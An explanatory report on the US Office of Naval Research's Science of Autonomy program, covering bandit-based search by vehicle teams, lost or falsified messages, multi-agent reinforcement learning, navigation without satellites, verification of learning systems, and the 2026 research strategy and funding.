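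Reverdy and colleagues also accounted for travel between zones, which the basic rule ignores. A vehicle that alternates between zones 20 kilometres apart spends most of its time in transit. They therefore had the vehicle commit to one option for a block of consecutive choices. Regret still grows only logarithmically, and the number of moves grows even more slowly. Another version handles cases where a vehicle can move only to neighbouring zones.

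The 2013 and 2015 papers each credit one ONR grant, one Army Research Office grant and a Defense Department fellowship, and the 2020 paper adds another grant from each office. None of their funding statements mentions Science of Autonomy. The work closely fits the program's request, but it can again be firmly described only as ONR-funded.

### Where the assumptions fail at sea

The guarantees above assume that each option's average reward never changes. In practice, rewards change as the ocean does, and the search itself can change them. A vehicle that finds a mine leaves one fewer to find, and an intruder may avoid a zone because a vehicle is there. The basic rule reacts slowly because it gives old samples the same weight as new ones. If zone A's average reward drops from 0.6 to 0.2 after 60 samples, its recorded average is still 0.47 after 30 more.

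Landgren and colleagues also assume a fixed, connected network in which every message arrives intact. In *One More Step Towards Reality*, Madhushani, Dubey and colleagues (2021) wrote that real networks are rarely like this, and worked out how regret changes when messages are lost, arrive late or contain false data. Leonard co-authored this study too.

They proved an upper limit on the team's regret when messages are lost. The limit's main term depends on the share of messages that get through and on the smallest number of fully linked groups into which the network can be divided. The table gives the resulting multiplier for four vehicles that share results only with their direct neighbours, where 1 is the value for a fully linked team with perfect communication.

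| Four vehicles | No messages lost | Half lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Ring | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Line | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Star | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

Losing half the messages raises the limit by 150% for the fully linked team and by 17% for the star, which has fewer links. These limits are worst-case guarantees, not forecasts. They also don't account for the loss of vehicles, which is why the ring and the line look equally good.

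In experiments where some agents had many more neighbours than others, the group's regret went up and down as the links became more reliable, instead of falling steadily. Well-connected agents learned quickly and stopped exploring. Their poorly connected neighbours then heard only about the option everyone already favoured, and had to explore the rest themselves. The proposed fix is for each agent to discard a set fraction of the messages it receives, which keeps the best-connected agents exploring for longer.

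Late messages are less of a problem if the delay is limited. The extra regret they cause depends mainly on the number of vehicles and the average delay, and hardly grows with the length of the mission. With four vehicles, an average delay of ten rounds and a gap of 0.1 between two zones, it is on the order of 4.

False data are worse than lost data. In the search example, suppose the teammate's 40 samples of zone B arrive with an average of 0.9 instead of the true 0.5. The vehicle then visits B 43 more times before returning to A. It would make 31 more visits if the message were lost, and none if the message were correct. A false report that a good zone is empty could do more damage, because the vehicle would have little reason to go back and check.

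Madhushani and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case that leaves exploration to a few well-placed agents. Its guaranteed limit on regret still includes a term proportional to both the length of the mission and the largest possible falsification. With four vehicles, two zones whose average rewards differ by 0.1, 1,000 rounds and reports that an enemy can shift by up to 0.05, that term is 400, ignoring constant factors. Choosing the wrong zone every time would produce the same regret. The algorithm might do far better in practice, but the guarantee offers almost no protection against an enemy that persistently falsifies reports.

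### Boats and aircraft outside the laboratory

ONR has also put groups of vehicles on the water and in the air. Duffie (2026), in *‘We Think in Decades’*, reported that in April 2026 Rachel Riley, the chief of naval research, listed "swarmboats in 2014" and the LOCUST (Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology) aircraft of 2015 among ONR's most successful investments. The ONR leaflet *ONR and Robotic and Autonomous Systems* includes "Swarming Craft" among the technologies it credits to ONR.

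Riley described a general path from basic research to partnerships with industry, but neither account connects the boats or the aircraft to Science of Autonomy. Neither gives the number of vehicles, their tasks or the part people played. A trial's value as evidence depends on those details, because ten boats following routes an operator drew show something quite different from ten boats dividing up a harbor among themselves.

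The Navy's September 2026 test at the Gray Flag exercise off Point Mugu, California, is easier to assess. A Navy office for strike planning tested a feature called Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning. According to *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026), staff planned what an aircraft would do and when, sent it the plan, and watched it carry the plan out. The test used one aircraft, an MQ-20 Avenger standing in for future models.

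People made the choices in advance, and the collaboration was between operators and one machine, so despite the name, this wasn't a team deciding under uncertainty. The office's program manager said the feature could reduce the burden on operators, which is useful but different from choosing between exploration and exploitation. Ceder credits the strike planning office, not ONR, so there is no basis for counting the test as a result of Science of Autonomy.

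Demonstrations can show things that the bandit studies can't, such as whether real radios, engines and software work together outdoors. But they are weak evidence of reliability, even when everything goes well. A system that fails 26% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all of ten independent trials. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 successes in a row, and the result applies only to the conditions of the trials.

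A test of robustness would have to cause problems deliberately and measure how much performance drops. With a team of boats, testers could remove one without warning, jam the links when the boats need to agree, or make one boat send false positions. With the aircraft at Point Mugu, they could cut the link halfway through the plan and move the target.

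## Learning during long missions, and the themes under the 2026 naval research strategy

The methods for choosing among search zones assume that someone listed the options before launch and that the vehicle still works as designed. Both assumptions may fail on a long mission. The Office of Naval Research therefore asks Science of Autonomy researchers for methods suited to missions that continue long after their initial information is out of date.

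It also expects long missions to run into failures nobody planned for. Engineers usually prepare for breakdowns by listing the ways each part can fail and choosing a response to each. Suppose a failure not on the list occurs about once every 1,000 hours of operation. A vehicle then has less than a 1% chance of meeting one on an eight-hour trip, but an 88% chance on a 90-day deployment. If a fin bends in an unexpected way while the vehicle is out of contact, the vehicle has to learn for itself how to steer again.

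To learn, a vehicle needs some sign of whether an action worked, but ONR points out that progress on these missions may be hard to judge. A vehicle may find no mines because the area is clear or because it missed them.

### Finding the way without satellites

A submerged vehicle has to keep correcting its estimate of where it is. Without satellite signals, it uses dead reckoning, adding up its speed and heading from its last known position, and small errors accumulate. A compass that is off by one degree puts the vehicle about 17 metres to one side after a kilometre and 175 metres after ten. An unmeasured current of 5 cm per second carries it 180 metres in an hour and more than 4 km in a day.

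Recognizing a landmark can remove most of this error. Suppose the vehicle's position estimate is uncertain by 100 metres when it recognizes a wreck that fixes its position to within 10. The standard method weights each estimate by one over its squared error, so the wreck counts 100 times as much as the dead reckoning, and the remaining error is just under 10 metres. The vehicle can also correct its earlier positions. Suppose it returns to a wreck it passed at the start and finds that its estimate is 150 metres off. If a steady current caused the drift, its recorded position halfway through the trip was about 75 metres off.

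Animals solve a similar problem, and in fiscal year 2010 ONR chose a MURI project on how they do it, led by Boston University neuroscientist Michael Hasselmo. The project was about grid cells and cognitive maps. A cognitive map is an animal's internal representation of its surroundings, which lets it take a shortcut it has never used. A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever the animal reaches any of the points in a regular triangular pattern across the ground. The spacing of the pattern differs between groups of cells.

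A simplified example on a straight track shows why several spacings are useful. Suppose three groups of cells fire every 3, 4 and 5 metres respectively. An animal 17 metres from the start is 2 metres past a firing point of the first group, 1 metre past one of the second and 2 metres past one of the third. No other whole-metre position in the first 60 metres gives that combination, so three short patterns can measure a long distance. But if the third reading is 3 metres instead of 2, the combination gives a position of 53 metres instead of 17. An animal using such a code needs landmarks or extra cells to detect these errors.

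Engineers can already correct dead reckoning with landmarks without copying grid cells. The argument for copying them is that brains may do this with less computing, or may recognize a place more reliably after it has changed. Either approach can be misled by a mistaken landmark. If the vehicle confuses one wreck with another 150 metres away, the same weighting moves its estimate 99% of the way to the wrong place. An enemy could cause this error with a decoy. Rejecting implausible matches would rule out a wreck a kilometre away, but probably not one 150 metres away.

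ONR was still interested in the brain as a model for robots in 2025, when it invited proposals for fiscal 2026. One topic in its *Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2025) is building brain-inspired processes into the large neural networks that control robots. Marc Steinberg, the Science of Autonomy program officer, is one of the topic's three contacts. According to the call, model networks with waves of activity like those in the brain's cortex learn 100 times faster and remember inputs 100 times longer, but the tasks aren't specified. The topic is mainly about handling and assembling objects by sight and touch, but it also calls for robots that can work out why a step failed and plan again, which a vehicle on a long mission would also need to do.

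### Why teammates disturb one another's learning

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives a reward, and adjusts its estimate of how good each action is. The simplest rule moves the estimate part of the way toward the latest result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

This works less well in a team. Suppose two boats can trap an intruder only by closing in from both sides at once. The first boat does its part, but the second is trying a different route and the intruder escapes. The first boat gets no reward, so it lowers its estimate of the value of an action that was right. It may then change its behavior, which makes the second boat's experience misleading in turn.

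Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues reduced this problem in *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2017) by building on an earlier method with two learning rates. Each agent uses the normal rate when a result is at least as good as expected and a smaller one when it is worse. Suppose the first boat's estimate is 5 and the failed attempt returns 0. A rate of 0.1 cuts the estimate to 4.5, while a rate of 0.01 cuts it only to 4.95. After ten such failures, the estimates would be about 1.7 and 4.5. The smaller rate gives the second boat time to finish experimenting before the first abandons a good action.

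Agents can't simply ignore bad results, because some have nothing to do with teammates. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 once in every ten tries and nothing otherwise, for a true average of 1. An agent that ignored every bad result would value the action at 10. With learning rates of 0.1 for good results and 0.01 for bad ones, the estimate settles at around 5.3, which is still far too high. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that their own agents also overestimated their rewards. In one of their tests, the method worked when the smaller rate was between 10% and 60% of the normal one, and worked best at 40% to 50%.

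Agents learn faster if they store past experiences and replay them, but this creates another problem when they have to coordinate. If two boats can succeed by both going north or both going south, replaying different memories may lead one to settle on north and the other on south, and they will fail. Omidshafiei and colleagues addressed this by making all the agents replay experiences from the same moments. The agents only have to agree on a starting number for their random choices before learning begins, so they need no messages afterward.

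The paper's motivating example is a team of underwater vehicles that repairs deep-sea equipment in different currents and light. The team can't use a separate plan for each set of conditions if it doesn't know which conditions it faces. The agents therefore first learned each task separately, and a single network then learned to imitate all the specialized networks. On grids from 3×3 to 6×6 squares, this network did almost as well as the specialized ones without being told which task it was doing. Agents that learned all the tasks at once did poorly, even with much more training.

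The tests were simple games in which agents had to capture moving targets at the same moment. On an 8×8 grid with two agents and one target, agents with a single learning rate scored 0.05 on average and agents with two rates scored 0.76. The maximum is 1, and the score falls by 5% with every step, so agents that always captured the target after five steps would score about 0.77. A harder version had two targets, and each agent lost sight of them 30% of the time. Agents with one rate became unstable on a 5×5 grid and learned nothing useful on larger ones, while those with two rates still learned to coordinate.

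These results are good evidence that the method works when teammates are experimenting and visibility is poor. They are weaker evidence about how it would perform on a long mission, because the agents learned over tens of thousands of rounds of training before the final tests, and a real team can't fail that often at sea. The method also doesn't address losses. Every agent has to take part in the capture, so a team that loses one can no longer earn any reward.

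Deception could be worse for these agents than for ordinary ones, because they raise their estimates of an action's reward faster than they lower them. Suppose an enemy tricks an agent into recording a reward of 5 for a worthless action. At the normal learning rate of 0.1, the agent's estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. It lowers estimates at a rate of only 0.01, so it needs 69 unrewarded tries to halve that error. An agent that always used the normal rate would need seven.

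Boeing and an ONR MURI grant helped pay for the study. The same grant supported *Multiagent Planning with Bayesian Nonparametric Asymptotics*, an MIT thesis. Neither funding statement mentions Science of Autonomy, so these two works also count only as ONR-funded.

By 2026, the 2017 method was one of many. A common approach since then has been to train agents together with information from the whole team and then let each act only on what it sees itself. That suits a team trained ashore better than one that has to keep learning at sea. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025) is closer to the naval problem. Its agents learn the value of the team's situation by exchanging messages with their neighbours. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) introduced another method for agents with an incomplete view. Researchers have better tools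 than in 2017 but are still working on how a team should learn when no member sees the whole scene.

### Checking a system that keeps changing

A vehicle that learns can adapt to a bent fin or a new current, but a test result applies only to the software version tested. If a vehicle changed its own controller every day for 90 days, and each version needed 59 trials to rule out a failure rate above 5%, testing every version would take 5,310 trials. With a weak communications link, nobody ashore could test a new version before the vehicle used it.

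Freezing the software at launch would avoid the problem but prevent the vehicle from adapting. One compromise is to let the vehicle learn within limits that never change. A boat moving at 5 metres per second that can slow by half a metre per second each second needs 25 metres to stop. A fixed rule could override the learned software and make the boat brake whenever it comes within 35 metres of a ship. Engineers can verify that rule once, however much the rest of the software changes. But the rule depends on accurate distances, so a boat relying on a position estimate 100 metres off might brake too late. Verifying the rule also doesn't show that the boat will complete its mission.

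So far, the program has responded by funding research on the question. The Office of Naval Research lists verification and safe autonomy among the program's basic research topics. In its early applied research, the program seeks systematic ways to test machine learning and biologically inspired methods, including whether they behave the same way each time, and studies that compare the strengths and weaknesses of new methods on naval problems. Until that work produces a dependable method, learning is easiest to justify where mistakes do little harm, such as in choosing where to take the next water sample, and hardest to justify near other ships or weapons.

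Another topic in the 2025 MURI call, under a different ONR officer, covers part of the same problem for generative AI. ONR wants quick tests for any trained model and continuous monitoring to detect worsening performance or tampering. Such monitoring would be valuable on a vehicle that learns, where a change in behavior could come from adaptation, damage or an attack.

### The themes in the 2026 strategy

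ONR published a new science and technology strategy on July 22, 2026. It divides the office's research into 11 focus areas and 63 narrower research areas. Most of Science of Autonomy's themes appear under "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Autonomy", whose research areas include machine learning, intelligent and collaborative agents, and testing and verification. Bio-inspired technology is under "Human and Biological Systems", as is research on teams of people and machines.

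The strategy also lists "Adversarial AI and Autonomy" as a research area, but gives only the heading. The program's own page doesn't mention deception, so work on false messages and decoys could belong here, but the heading could equally cover attacks on an enemy's systems.

The larger change is in how the Office of Naval Research (ONR) chooses what to fund. Its "Only ONR" test asks whether a technology could make something entirely new possible and whether the Navy is its only likely market. ONR takes on problems that score high on both. Other organizations, such as the Navy's warfare centers and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, are better placed to handle the rest. Rachel Riley, the chief of naval research, gave a simpler version in Defense One's *Navy preps science-and-tech strategy built for speed and focus*, saying that industry will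 eventually invest where there is profit to be made. Her favorite example of a technology with little commercial market is the submarine, because few companies need a very quiet vessel that stays underwater for a long time.

The strategy states that the Office of Naval Research (ONR) will divest from projects that don't fit, and ONR's *ONR Announces New 2026 Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) repeats this. Every program must also have a credible path to use by the Navy or Marine Corps.

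Science of Autonomy asks for methods that are not specific to one type of vehicle, which puts it in an awkward position here because companies are more likely to want general methods too. Warehouse operators and drone makers have good reasons to pay for research on teams of robots. They have much less reason to pay for research on teams that must work underwater for months with almost no communication, so researchers who take the program's naval conditions seriously have a stronger case for funding.

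The strategy gives basic research more latitude under the test, because early science seldom offers returns that attract investors, and narrows that latitude as work becomes more applied. A MURI team that studies grid cells should therefore be safer than an early applied project that tests search software on boats. That would be unfortunate, because the program relies on applied projects to find out whether its methods work under naval conditions.

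No public source shows that the program's status has changed. The strategy doesn't mention Science of Autonomy, but it is organized by subject and names few programs. In April 2026, the program's page still listed Steinberg as program officer and explained how to apply. That was before the strategy came out, so the page doesn't show what ONR decided afterward.

Riley's remarks in June suggest that research on multi-vehicle coordination is secure. According to Defense One, she said ONR was funding academic research on how insects and birds swarm, to model their coordination mathematically and apply it to unmanned vehicles. She called having one person control many vehicles a grand challenge, and said too many current approaches resembled "little kids playing soccer". She warned that controlling vehicles underwater is a different problem from controlling them in the air.

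The strategy may also change how the research gets done. ONR plans to use AI to carry out basic and applied research and to help program officers follow new work, according to DefenseScoop's *ONR launching ‘research by AI’ initiative*. Because checking the results by hand or by experiment could cancel out much of the gain in speed, ONR will also explore having independent AI systems do some of the checking. If this works, autonomy researchers could produce candidate methods much faster, which would make the shortage of good ways to test them at sea more pressing.

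### New awards and the way to the fleet

On October 29, 2026, the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced the latest MURI awards, which give $150 million to 20 teams at 57 American institutions, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026). Researchers submitted 451 short proposals, which reviewers narrowed to 74 full ones. The call had 22 topics across the three research offices, so at least two received no award. The announcement's totals don't show whether Steinberg's topics received awards.

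Steinberg is the first contact for one of those topics, on how machines might acquire physical skills. People first learn a task step by step, but with practice it becomes automatic, and even experts can't fully explain what they do. The Office of Naval Research gives this as a reason many attempts to copy human skill in robots have failed over the past half century. It wrote in 2025 that it was still remarkably hard for machines to build complex models from toy construction sets meant for children aged seven to twelve. The proposed problems include repairing a structure when a part is missing and maneuvering a vehicle aggressively in unfamiliar surroundings. Both extend the program's old interest in failures that nobody had listed in advance, but the emphasis has moved from teams toward the skill of a single machine.

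Even a successful method may not reach the fleet. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, issued a classified report on the Navy's work on robotic and autonomous systems in March 2025 and released a public version in June 2026. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that the Navy had researched such systems for decades but had limited success in turning them into programs that buy equipment. The auditors, who interviewed more than 200 officials, blamed leadership changes, shifting priorities, and a system organized around individual ships, submarines and aircraft.

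That last problem matters most for research like this. Software that lets boats, aircraft and underwater vehicles divide up a search could help all three, but managers who buy only one type of vehicle may not see how widely the others need it. The software also has to compete with traditional ships for money. The audit didn't assess Science of Autonomy, so it isn't evidence against the program's methods, but it does show why good methods could go unused.

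Most of GAO's findings describe the Navy as of March 2025. Later that year, the Navy reorganized, putting the purchase of robotic and autonomous systems under a single executive, and GAO says such changes may address its recommendations. GAO also favors leading companies' practice of building products in short cycles and revising requirements as users respond. That approach would suit software that improves with experience, provided the Navy can test new versions as quickly as developers produce them.
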